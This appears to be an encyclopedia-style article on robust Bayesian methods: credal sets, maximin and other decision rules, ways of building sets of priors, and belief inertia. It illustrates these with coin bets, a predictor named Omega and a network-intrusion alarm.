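# Robust Bayesian methods for agents that face adversaries and predictors

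## What a set of priors is and why an agent might need one

Robust Bayesian methods are techniques for reasoning and acting under uncertainty that use a set of probability distributions where standard Bayesian theory uses one. Statisticians developed them from about 1950 onwards, largely to find out how much a conclusion depended on a starting distribution that nobody could state exactly. Philosophers and economists used the same mathematics to describe people who have too little evidence to settle on a single probability. More recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have used it for machines that must act in a world too complicated for them to model fully. Here, "agent" means anything that observes, acts and receives a reward, which covers all of these cases.

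### One coin, one prior or many

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts from a prior, the probability distribution it holds before it sees evidence. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin that look alike. One lands heads with probability 0.4, the other with probability 0.7. An agent that considers both kinds equally likely assigns a probability of 0.55 to heads on the first toss. It learns by conditioning. After observing E, its probability for X becomes the probability of X and E together, divided by the probability of E. Two heads in a row have probability ½ × 0.49 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.325, so after one head the agent expects another with probability 0.325/0.55, or about 0.59.

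The agent chooses the option with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone offers an even-money bet of 1 on either side of the first toss. If heads has probability p, a bet on heads has expected reward 2p − 1 and a bet on tails has 1 − 2p. When p is 0.55, these are 0.10 and −0.10, and refusing is worth 0, so the agent bets on heads. Because the two bets have opposite expected rewards, an agent with a single prior always finds at least one of them acceptable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) observes.

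But the agent had no basis for giving the two models an even chance. The mint may ship almost nothing but the 0.4 coin. An agent that doesn't want to pick a weight arbitrarily can keep every possible weight, from certainty in one model to certainty in the other, and its probability for heads then covers the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. Such a collection is a credal set. It is closed, meaning that it includes its limits, and convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The agent's uncertainty about the weight is Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, because the agent assigns no single probability to it. A toss of a coin known to be the 0.7 model involves only ordinary uncertainty, because the agent can give heads a probability of 0.7.

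With a set in hand, the agent can ask for the lower expectation of each option, the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it. For the bet on heads this is −0.2, reached at 0.4. For the bet on tails it is −0.4, reached at 0.7. Refusing is worth 0 whatever the coin. The maximin rule, which picks the option with the highest lower expectation, therefore refuses both bets. (Other rules for choosing from a credal set exist, and some give different advice.)

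A Bayesian with a single prior can also hold the number 0.55 with little confidence, and the difference in confidence affects how the agent learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has ever tossed. A single prior may give both coins a 0.5 probability of heads, but one more head barely moves the estimate for the tested coin and moves the other a good deal. A set of priors can instead give the tested coin exactly 0.5 and the untested one every probability from 0 to 1. The single prior gives the agent no reason to prefer the tested coin for a single bet today, yet many people do prefer it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether they are right.

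### Origins

The worst-case rule is older than the set of priors. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated every statistical procedure as a decision with an associated risk and compared two ways of choosing one. A Bayes solution has the lowest average risk under a given prior. A minimax solution has the lowest maximum risk over all the distributions that the statistician thinks possible; it is called maximin when stated in rewards instead of losses. Wald thought minimax reasonable where no prior exists or where the experimenter does not know it. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the Bayes solution for a "least favorable" prior, the one that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. Wald's earlier article, also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, derived the existence of minimax solutions from theorems about two-person zero-sum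 games, which are the source of the imaginary opponent in robust Bayesian theory.

The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can only be placed within some interval of values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Herbert Robbins proposed choosing a family of priors, written Γ, and guarding against the worst prior in it, a method called Gamma-minimax. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR* (Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues) describes this as a compromise between holding one subjective prior and holding none. *Γ-Minimax* (Vidakovic, 2000) shows that the method is Bayesian when the family contains a single prior and becomes Wald's minimax method when the family contains all distributions.

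One widely used set of priors is Peter Huber's contamination class, in which each member mixes a stated prior with a small share of any other distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how much posterior probabilities vary across that class. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the subject as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". A statistician with that aim can stop after reporting the range, but an agent has to act, so it also needs a decision rule.

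The philosopher Isaac Levi defended convex credal sets from the 1970s on. He insisted that someone can refuse to name a precise probability because they have clearly judged that the evidence supports none, rather than because they are confused. Peter Walley's 1991 book gave the field's most complete theory for many years and made "imprecise probability" the field's usual name.

An experiment led economists to sets of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with two urns of 100 balls described by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion. A correct guess at the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Subjects were indifferent between the colours in each urn, yet preferred either bet on A to either bet on B. No single prior explains these preferences, because black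 and red in urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must sum to one. A set of priors containing every possible mixture explains them if subjects rank bets by lower expectation, which is $50 for a bet on A and $0 for a bet on B.

Gilboa and Schmeidler then proved, in a 1989 paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*, which patterns of preference come from such a set. Two of their axioms are unusual. Under the first, mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the agent's preference between them. Under the second, an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. These two axioms and some standard ones all hold exactly when the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors.

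### When the truth is missing from the prior

These authors all worried about evidence too weak to fix a probability, but an agent may also fail to consider the true hypothesis at all. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, bases the case for sets of priors on the failure of this assumption. If realizability holds and the prior gives the truth some positive probability, however small, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions come to match the true environment along the course of action it follows, though it may stay wrong forever about what other actions would have brought. If the prior gives the truth probability zero, it is misspecified and the guarantee no longer applies.

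Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Suppose an agent believes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. Its predictions follow Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the agent never notices the pattern, but its estimate settles at 1/2, which is the best that any fixed bias can do.

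Gelb's bad case is a sequence of runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Laplace's rule gives the following predictions when the run changes.

| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
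| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

The estimate swings forever between about one third and two thirds, and at each change it favours the side that is about to disappear. It crosses one half roughly a third of the way through the new run, so each period in which it favours the wrong side lasts twice as long as the one before.

How much an agent loses by using a bad model depends on who it bets against. If it makes even-money bets on whichever side it thinks likelier, it loses for the first third of each run and wins for the rest, so it makes a2 good profit even though its model is very poor. Suppose instead that a bookmaker who knows the pattern sells the agent a ticket before every toss that pays 1 if the coin lands on the side the bookmaker knows will not come up. The ticket is priced slightly below the agent's own probability for that side, so the agent buys it every time. The agent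 pays about 0.67 a ticket at the start of a run and about 0.33 at the end, and collects nothing. It loses about 0.46 a toss on average, with no prospect of improvement.

A set of priors helps here because it can describe part of an environment correctly and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose that every even-numbered toss of a coin lands heads, while the odd-numbered tosses come from a process too complicated for the agent to compute. A Bayesian with a single prior must put some distribution on the odd tosses, and will get it wrong. The set of all distributions that give heads probability 1 on even tosses contains the true distribution, whatever process produces the odd ones. A maximin agent with this set bets on heads at even money on even tosses and declines to bet on odd ones. A set can also be misspecified. If an even toss ever lands tails, the true distribution is outside this set.

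Gelb argues that a real agent's prior over fully specified hypotheses never includes the truth. An agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, and a fully specified hypothesis about a world that contains the agent takes more. The same limit applies when agents model one another. Suppose Omega, a character from thought experiments in decision theory, can model an agent called Bob perfectly. Bob's model of Omega must then be imperfect, because a perfect one would contain a perfect model of Bob.

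A reader of the essay doubted that a learner must be able to run a hypothesis in order to identify it. Suppose a learner knows that a function returns, for every graph, either the size of the largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest independent set (a group with no joins at all). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can find out which one the function returns by submitting a single graph of n points with every pair joined. The answer is n for cliques and 1 for independent sets. Someone replied under the essay that the example was valid but contrived, because nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about the universe, but the reader's objection still matters for smaller problems,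 where a crude hypothesis about something very complex may be all the agent needs.

### Indifferent environments, adversaries and predictors

The doubling coin and the bookmaker harm the agent in different ways, and the difference affects what a model has to contain. The coin belongs to an indifferent environment, which follows a rule that does not depend on the agent's reward or policy. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. An indifferent environment may react to the agent's actions, as a door reacts to a push, but its reactions are not aimed at the agent's mistakes.

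A maximin agent reasons as if an adversary will choose the distribution from the credal set that gives it the lowest expected reward. Usually no such adversary exists, but this reasoning gives the agent a guarantee. Whichever distribution in the set is true, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation of what it chose. The guarantee also holds when a coin flip decides the outcome, though the agent may then be needlessly cautious.

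A predictor responds to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. It need not be hostile. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will not take a smaller, visible prize. The bookmaker is not a predictor, because it only needs to know about the coin and the agent's current probabilities. In the bet that follows, Omega is both an adversary and a predictor.

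### Omega's two questions

Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega knows both answers, foresees how its opponent would bet on each question, and asks one of the two. The opponent may bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

Bob is a Bayesian with one prior. He makes what Gelb calls a normal causality assumption, that his choice of answer has no influence on the real one. He also assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of how he would bet. So whatever question he hears, he assigns some probability to yes, and at least one of the two answers has a probability of 0.5 or more. Betting on that answer has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so he bets. He bets even if he distrusts Omega. For example, if he suspects that Omega tends to ask A when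 the answer is no, he bets no.

But Omega knows how Bob would answer both questions. Bob is right on both with probability 1/4, and otherwise Omega can ask him one that he gets wrong. His expected reward per round is therefore 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.475. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair beforehand but guarantee a loss. The term is a little strong for a single round, which Bob wins one time in four, but over many rounds he is almost certain to lose overall.

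Ingrid's credal set contains every distribution that makes the four combinations of answers equally likely, with any rule for which question Omega asks. If she plans to say yes to both questions, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks A whenever only A's answer is no, and B whenever only B's is, which gives her an expected reward of −0.475. The set includes a corresponding distribution for each of the other three pairs of answers. If she bets on one question and declines the other, her expected reward can fall slightly lower, to −0.5, because Omega can ask the chosen question exactly when her answer is wrong. Declining both gives her an expected reward of 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines both under the maximin rule.

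The figure of −0.475 depends on the two answers being independent. If c is the probability that a pair of bets is right on both questions, Omega can hold the expected reward down to 2.1c − 1. An agent that knows only that each answer has even odds, and not how the two are related, can only bound c between 0 and 1/2, so its lower expectation for betting falls to −1.

Ingrid's refusal also depends on Omega foreseeing her actual answers. If she could settle each answer by a coin toss hidden from Omega, she would have an even chance of being right on any question, for an expected payoff of 0.05 under every distribution in her set. She would then bet under the maximin rule.

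A single prior can also justify refusing to bet. A third bettor, Carol, has one in which the question depends on her planned answers. Omega asks a question she would get wrong if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. Every betting plan then has negative expected reward, so Carol declines as firmly as Ingrid does. She doesn't need to be certain that Omega is hostile. If she gives probability w to this hostile Omega and the rest to an Omega that picks blindly, answering both questions has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.525w, which is negative when w exceeds 2/21, a little under ten per cent.

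Carol gives up Bob's assumption that the correct answer is independent of the one given. Suppose she is sure that she faces the hostile Omega, and she hears question A. If she had planned to say yes to both questions, the probability that A's answer is yes is 1/4. If she had planned to say no to both, it is 3/4. Her own answer is now evidence about a fact that was settled before she spoke, though nothing she does alters that fact. Her plan influences which question Omega asks, through Omega's forecast, and this is ordinary causation if she fixes the plan before Omega moves. The difficulty arises if she reconsiders after hearing the question. Question and answer are both fixed by then, so a strictly causal reasoner will conclude that some side has at least even odds and bet on it, as Bob does. Carol must therefore either commit herself beforehand or let her own choice count as evidence. Gelb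 is right that the Bayesian must drop the causality assumption or lose money, but dropping it is a real option, and a smaller concession than Gelb's phrase "an odd causal structure" suggests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related reply to Ellsberg's urns from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In everyday life, whoever offers a bet probably has an advantage, so people who avoid the unknown urn may be applying a sensible habit. A game-theoretic model with precise probabilities can reproduce their choices. This general mistrust is reason enough to decline when the other party decides which side of the bet to offer. In Omega's game the bettor picks the side, and so has a reason to decline only if they specifically suspect that Omega has foreseen their answer.

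Carol can also learn that suspicion easily. Suppose she starts at w = 0.01, low enough that she bets. Each loss multiplies the odds of the hostile hypothesis by 1.5 and each win halves them. Against a real Omega, w passes 2/21 after about 18 to 20 rounds on average, and she stops betting, having lost about 9. She needs only the crude hypothesis that her answers turn out wrong three times in four, not a model of how Omega thinks. Bob never stops because his prior gives that hypothesis probability zero. His prior is misspecified, as it was with the doubling coin.

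The bet therefore does not show that a Bayesian cannot refuse, but it does show what each bettor has to assume. Carol needs a hypothesis about prediction and a weight for it. Ingrid needs neither, and every distribution in her set respects Bob's independence assumption. Her own plan matters only when she takes the minimum, because each plan has a different worst distribution. She forgoes a gain whenever Omega is harmless. If Omega picks its questions by tossing a coin, Bob gains 0.05 a round on average, while Ingrid still declines and gains nothing.

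## Building the set of priors

Most methods for building a credal set start from a baseline, the single prior that an ordinary Bayesian would use, and add every distribution close to it. The methods differ in how they define closeness, and so in which mistakes in the baseline they guard against.

Suppose an agent guards a computer network, and its baseline probability of an attack on any given day is 0.1. An alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if there is an attack and 0.1 if there is not. With this baseline, the probability of an attack with an alarm is 0.08 and the probability of a false alarm is 0.09, so after an alarm the probability of an attack is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. For any other prior probability p, the probability of an attack is 8p/(1 + 7p) after an alarm and 2p/(9 − 7p) after a day with no alarm.

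### Contaminating the baseline

Huber's contamination class consists of the distributions (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where P₀ is the baseline and Q can be any distribution. Berger and Berliner interpret ε as the amount of error in the baseline that the analyst thinks possible. If the baseline probability of an attack is 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the probability of an attack is 0.09 + 0.1q, where q is the probability under Q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the result ranges from 0.09 to 0.19. This range extends further above the baseline than below it because 0.1 is closer to 0 than to 1.

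To update, the agent conditions every member of the set. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) relies on the result that it is enough to condition the vertices, which are the members that are not mixtures of other members. Here the vertices are 0.09 and 0.19, and they give a posterior interval of about 0.44 to 0.65.

The same bounds can be calculated by formula when there are many hypotheses. Let A be the event of interest and E the evidence. The lower bound is (1 − ε)P₀(A and E) divided by (1 − ε)P₀(E) + εM, where M is the highest probability that any hypothesis outside A gives to E. In the example this is 0.072/(0.153 + 0.010). For the upper bound, M is the highest probability that any hypothesis inside A gives to E, and the numerator also includes εM, which gives (0.072 + 0.080)/(0.153 + 0.080).

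Contamination suits a baseline that is mostly right but may have missed something, because Q can put all its weight on whatever the baseline missed. However, this can make the set too wide. Suppose a new kind of intrusion has a baseline probability of 0.001 and always leaves a log entry that otherwise appears with probability 0.01. After the entry appears, the baseline probability of the intrusion is 0.09, but the contamination set allows anything from 0.08 to 0.92. For problems with a continuous unknown, Berger and Berliner also study narrower classes, which require either that Q be symmetric with a single peak or that the whole mixture have a single peak. These classes exclude priors with an isolated spike.

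### Bounding the odds

A density-ratio set limits the odds between any two events. In its simplest form, every member's odds lie within a factor k of the baseline odds. If the baseline odds of an attack are 1:9 and k is 2, the odds range from 1:18 to 2:9 (probabilities of 0.05 to 0.18). An alarm multiplies all the odds by eight, so the posterior probability ranges from 0.31 to 0.64.

For a single yes-or-no question, any credal set is an interval, and these two constructions differ only in where the interval ends. The log entry shows the difference more clearly. With k at 2, the density-ratio set keeps the probability of the new intrusion between 0.05 and 0.17, because no member can more than double the intrusion's odds. A density-ratio set is therefore the better choice when the baseline has every proportion roughly right, but a poor choice when the baseline may underestimate a probability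 by a factor of a hundred.

### Staying within a distance

Another approach is to choose a measure of distance between distributions and include every prior within a given distance of the baseline. In *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig build a set of this general kind around a benchmark prior and, after the data arrive, look for the decision with the best worst case.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A radius of 0.1 allows any probability of attack from 0 to 0.2, and after an alarm the interval is 0 to 0.67. The lower end stays at 0 after any number of alarms because the set includes a prior that gives an attack zero probability.

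The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from P₀ is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) ln(P(x)/P₀(x)). A radius of 0.0366 puts the upper end of the prior interval at 0.19, as contamination did, but lowers the lower end to 0.03. After an alarm, the interval is 0.20 to 0.65. The divergence is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an outcome that P₀ rules out, so every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball rules out whatever the baseline does. This is a serious weakness against an opponent who may invent a new method.

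Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Each movement counts as the amount of probability times the distance it moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. It is useful when outcomes are quantities, such as damage. Suppose that under the baseline an attack has probability 0.1 and does 10 units of damage, so expected damage is 1. Within a radius of 1, the probability of an attack can rise to 0.2, the damage from each attack can rise to 20, or 0.01 of the probability can move from no damage to 100 units. Each change raises expected damage to 2, the maximum within the set. The set includes disasters that the baseline omitted, but it allows larger ones only at lower probabilities.

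### Fixing only a few features

Sometimes the agent has no baseline for the whole problem but trusts a few figures. Suppose it knows that attacks happen on 10 per cent of days and alarms on 17 per cent, but not how often they coincide. The set then contains every joint distribution with those two marginals, which Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call a Fréchet class. The probability that an attack and an alarm coincide can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so the probability of an attack is between 0 and 0.59 on a day with an alarm and between 0 and 0.12 on a day without one. Before the observation, the probability of an attack was exactly 0.1, and it widens to an interval whether or not there is an alarm, which is called dilation. In return, the agent avoids relying on a wrong assumption about how attacks and alarms are related.

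Fixing an average can cause more trouble, because priors that share it may never come to agree. Suppose the agent doesn't know the long-run rate of attacks and admits every prior over that rate whose mean is 0.1. Under each of these priors, the probability of an attack tomorrow is 0.1. One prior puts a probability of about 0.1 on a rate of 0.999 and the rest on a rate of zero. Another puts about 0.9 on a rate of 0.001 and the rest on a rate of one. Once the agent has seen one attack and one day without an attack, it can rule out rates of zero and one. The probability of an attack tomorrow is then 0.999 under the first prior and 0.001 under the second, and more data will not change either.

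*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) shows that conclusions are robust when the set of priors has finitely many adjustable parameters, but brittle when the set is defined by finitely many constraints on an infinite-dimensional space of priors. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) adds that a strong constraint on how probable the data can be makes the conclusions robust but prevents learning, while relaxing it allows learning but makes the conclusions brittle.

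### Counting from nothing

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model needs no baseline. It applies to repeated observations that fall into categories, such as days with and without an attack. A Dirichlet prior acts like s imaginary past observations, with a share tᵢ of them in category i. After n real observations, nᵢ of them in category i, the expected probability of that category is (nᵢ + stᵢ)/(n + s). The model fixes s, usually between 1 and 2, and allows every possible set of shares. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Hutter, 2009) gives the resulting interval for the expected probability, from nᵢ/(n + s) to (nᵢ + s)/(n + s).

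Before the agent sees any data, the interval for the probability of an attack is 0 to 1. If s is 2 and the agent has seen 2 attacks in 20 days, the interval is 2/22 to 4/22, or 0.09 to 0.18. After an alarm the next day, the interval is 0.44 to 0.64.

Walley's model avoids an old problem with single uniform priors, in which the probability of an outcome depends on how the outcomes are divided. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, gives the example of an urn of marbles of unknown colours. If the outcomes are "black" and "not black", a uniform prior gives black a probability of 1/2. If they are the eleven basic colour terms of English, it gives 1/11. Walley's interval for black is the same however finely the outcomes are divided.

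The model also helps with choosing ε. After n days of records, its interval for predicting the next day is the same as the one contamination gives when the baseline is the observed frequency and ε is s/(n + s). With s at 2, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to 18 days of records, and an ε of about 0.02 corresponds to 100 days. This applies only if the days are alike, and an opponent may change its behavior from one day to the next.

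### Checking the choice

A designer can try several values of ε and see which conclusions change.

| ε | Prior interval | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 to 0.109 | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.024 to 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 to 0.145 | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.023 to 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.44 to 0.65 | 0.022 to 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.41 to 0.76 | 0.019 to 0.080 |
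| 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.91 | 0.012 to 0.214 |

How much this matters depends on the decision. If disconnecting the network is the better choice whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.4, an alarm justifies disconnecting for every ε up to 0.23. If the threshold is 0.5, different priors in the set lead to different decisions once ε exceeds 0.012. Staying connected is then best under the baseline prior, but choosing it on that basis requires almost complete trust in the figure of 0.1.

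A wide interval in one part of a model can matter very little elsewhere. Cozman gives the example of a 17-variable model for diagnosing car faults. With an ε of 0.2, the probability that the battery is old ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, and the probability that the lights work when battery power is good ranges from 0.8 to 0.94. But given that the car will not start, the probability that battery power is good varies only from 0.70 to 0.73. Exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of such intervals grows, because one way of combining them requires an ordinary Bayesian calculation for every combination of vertices, or 1,024 calculations for ten variables with two vertices each.

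### When the opponent acts outside the set

These checks vary only the quantities the designer thought to vary. The set from 0.09 to 0.19 allows for error in the frequency of attacks but assumes that the alarm's behaviour is fixed. An attacker who studies the alarm may reduce the alarm's chance of detecting an attack from 0.8 to 0.2. If attacks also come at the highest rate in the set, 0.19, the true probability of an attack after no alarm is 0.17, but the upper end of the agent's interval is only 0.05.

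The guarantee then fails. Suppose that staying connected earns 1 on a day without an attack and −10 on a day with one, and that disconnecting earns 0. When there is no alarm, the agent's highest probability of an attack is about 0.05, which makes its lower expectation for staying connected about 0.46. It therefore stays connected, although its true expected reward for doing so is −0.90.

One repair is to contaminate the whole joint distribution of attacks and alarms. Cozman calls this a global perturbation, as opposed to a local one, which affects a single variable. With ε at 0.1, the interval becomes 0.02 to 0.14 after no alarm and 0.28 to 0.68 after an alarm. But every distribution in this set still gives nine tenths of its weight to the old model, in which the alarm detects most attacks, so the set excludes an attacker who evades the alarm most of the time. The designer can include that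 attacker by letting the detection probability range from 0.2 to 0.8 and allowing every combination of it with the attack probability, which makes the set rectangular. The interval after no alarm is then 0.02 to 0.17, and the maximin agent disconnects. If the attacker is in fact ordinary, the agent loses about 0.73 by disconnecting on each day without an alarm.

For each probability in the model, the designer should ask whether the opponent can change it and by how much. An attacker can strike more often, evade detection, or set off false alarms until everyone ignores them. If the attacker can also learn the agent's policy before choosing what to do, the set of priors may have to depend on that policy.

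A set can also start wide and become too narrow. After 98 days without an attack, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 puts the probability of an attack tomorrow between 0 and 0.02, though the attacker may have spent those days preparing. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that with this s the model learns too fast from zero counts, and recommends an interval of values for s. If the agent's prior interval is 0.09 to 0.19 and it sees no attack in 50 days, its upper probability falls to 0.007 with s fixed at 2, but only to 0.054 with s anywhere from 2 to 20.

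### When evidence never narrows the set

Admitting every prior guards against a set that is too narrow, but it prevents the agent from learning. Priors of 0 and 1 stay the same after any number of alarms. The posterior varies continuously with the prior between these extremes, so the interval of posteriors still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces discussion of it back to Levi. Walley was untroubled by it because he considered complete ignorance a trivial state and thought nobody should expect much from a model of it.

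Narrowing the set slightly to exclude the extreme priors solves this problem. If the prior probability of an attack ranges from 0.001 to 0.999, four alarms raise the lower end to 0.80, provided each alarm is independent evidence about the same attack. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) reports that Walley later obtained useful and reliable inferences by contaminating a fixed prior, with ε below one half, instead of admitting every prior.

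The imprecise Dirichlet model also begins with an interval from 0 to 1, but its interval narrows because the agent sees the outcomes themselves, and one observed attack refutes the hypothesis that attacks never happen. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that the interval does not narrow if the agent never learns directly whether an attack took place and sees only an alarm that can err. Every sequence of alarms is then possible even if attacks never happen, because all the alarms could be false, and even if attacks happen every day, because the alarm could miss them. No record of alarms can rule out the priors concentrated near those two extremes, so the interval for the probability of an attack tomorrow remains 0 to 1 forever.

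The theorem of Piatti and colleagues applies to any set of priors that starts with a 0-to-1 interval, provided the observed data had a positive probability under every possible rate. The size of the error makes no difference, so even an alarm that is wrong once in a million times prevents all learning, whereas an agent with a single ordinary prior could ignore so small an error. An agent with the 0-to-1 interval needs at least one observation that only an attack could produce to raise the lower end above 0, and at least one that an attack could never produce to bring the upper end below 1. A designer can therefore have some days fully investigated, or start with a narrower set. Piatti and colleagues favour research on priors that are weak but stronger than Walley's, even if this means losing the property that made the urn's interval independent of how someone divides the colours.

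Other proposals change how the agent learns. It could discard priors that gave the evidence a very low probability, a remedy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as promising but unfinished. Suppose it keeps only those that gave the evidence at least a tenth of the highest probability that any prior gave it. If the agent's interval starts as 0 to 1, the first alarm eliminates no priors, and the second raises the lower end from 0 to 0.86. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, and the size of the jump shows how much the result depends on it. Gong and Meng prove that conditioning every member of the set can never narrow a 0-to-1 interval, while an alternative called Dempster's rule can. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes requirements on the set as a whole as well as on each member.

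How often inertia arises depends on why someone adopted a set of priors. Vallinder argues against the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that a rational agent's set should contain every prior compatible with its evidence. A new agent has almost no evidence, so its set would contain almost every prior, and Vallinder argues that inertia would then affect nearly all its beliefs. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, warns that an agent's beliefs may also come to depend on whether it thought of a new possibility before or after it received the evidence. The problem is easier for a designer than for Joyce, because a designer need not include every prior that the evidence permits.

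### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

This freedom invites the objection that nobody can justify an interval of exactly 0.09 to 0.19 any more than a prior of exactly 0.1, and avoiding such unjustified precision was the reason for using a set. Vallinder argues that an agent that avoids inertia must choose its initial set largely by subjective judgement, and so loses much of its claimed advantage over a Bayesian who chooses a single prior that way.

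Adding another level of uncertainty doesn't help. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over the interval from 0.09 to 0.19, it treats any bet on an attack as an agent with a single prior of 0.14 would, and its probability after an alarm is 0.57. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, try sets of priors over priors, then sets of priors over those, and so on. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that if no level excludes any prior, the highest levels converge on a uniform distribution over the original set. For a yes-or-no question about which the agent knows nothing, that is equivalent to a single prior of one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pragmatic answer to the regress, which is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires.

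The objection is right that choosing a set still requires judgement, because the boundary affects decisions. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.12 moves the upper end of the posterior range after an alarm from 0.65 to 0.68, which could change what a maximin agent does. But a designer who is unsure where to put the boundary can always widen the set to be safer, because a guarantee that holds for every prior in a large set also holds for every prior in a smaller set inside it. With a single prior of 0.1, there is no general way of knowing whether 0.08 or 0.12 would be safer, since that depends on the bet. The drawback of widening the set is that the agent becomes more cautious and learns more slowly.

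Facts can also determine part of the boundary of the set of priors. An attacker with one machine can send only a limited amount of traffic, and a sensor has fixed physical limits. Such limits give a reason to put the boundary in one place rather than another, while the choice of a single prior for the attacker's behaviour usually has no comparable justification.

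## Choosing a decision rule

A credal set gives each option a range of expected rewards, and the agent can use any of several rules to choose between options based on those ranges. The rules all maximise expected reward when the set contains a single distribution, but they can disagree when it contains more.

One small problem is enough to compare the decision rules. One of two states will occur, and the probability p of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

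| Option | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Expected reward | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 to 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) | 3 to 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### Scoring options and excluding them

A maximin agent compares the lowest expected rewards and takes C, while a maximax agent compares the highest and takes A or B. The Hurwicz rule averages the lowest and highest expected rewards, with fixed weights h and 1 − h. A and B then each score 7 − 4h, so the agent takes one of them when h is below 0.75 and takes C when it is above. The weight h expresses how cautious the agent is, and evidence about the states does not determine it.

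Other rules exclude some options without choosing among the rest. E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi championed, keeps an option if it has the highest expected reward under at least one distribution in the set. A qualifies when p is 0.5 or more, and B when p is 0.5 or less. C, the maximin agent's choice, never qualifies, because for any p either A or B is worth at least 5.

Peter Walley's more lenient rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single other option has a higher expected reward under every distribution. A beats C when p is above 0.4, and B beats C when p is below 0.6, but neither beats C across the whole range, so maximality does not exclude C. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes maximality as a natural extension of maximising expected utility.

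Interval dominance is more lenient still. It excludes an option only if its whole range of expected reward lies below the range of some rival. A, B and C all survive this rule too. Suppose another option, D, pays 10.5 in state 1 and loses 2 in state 2, so that its expected reward runs from 1.75 to 6.75. A is better than D under every distribution, by between 0.25 and 1.25, so maximality excludes D. Interval dominance keeps D because its range overlaps all the others. Comparing ranges ignores the fact that A and D do well and badly under the same distributions.

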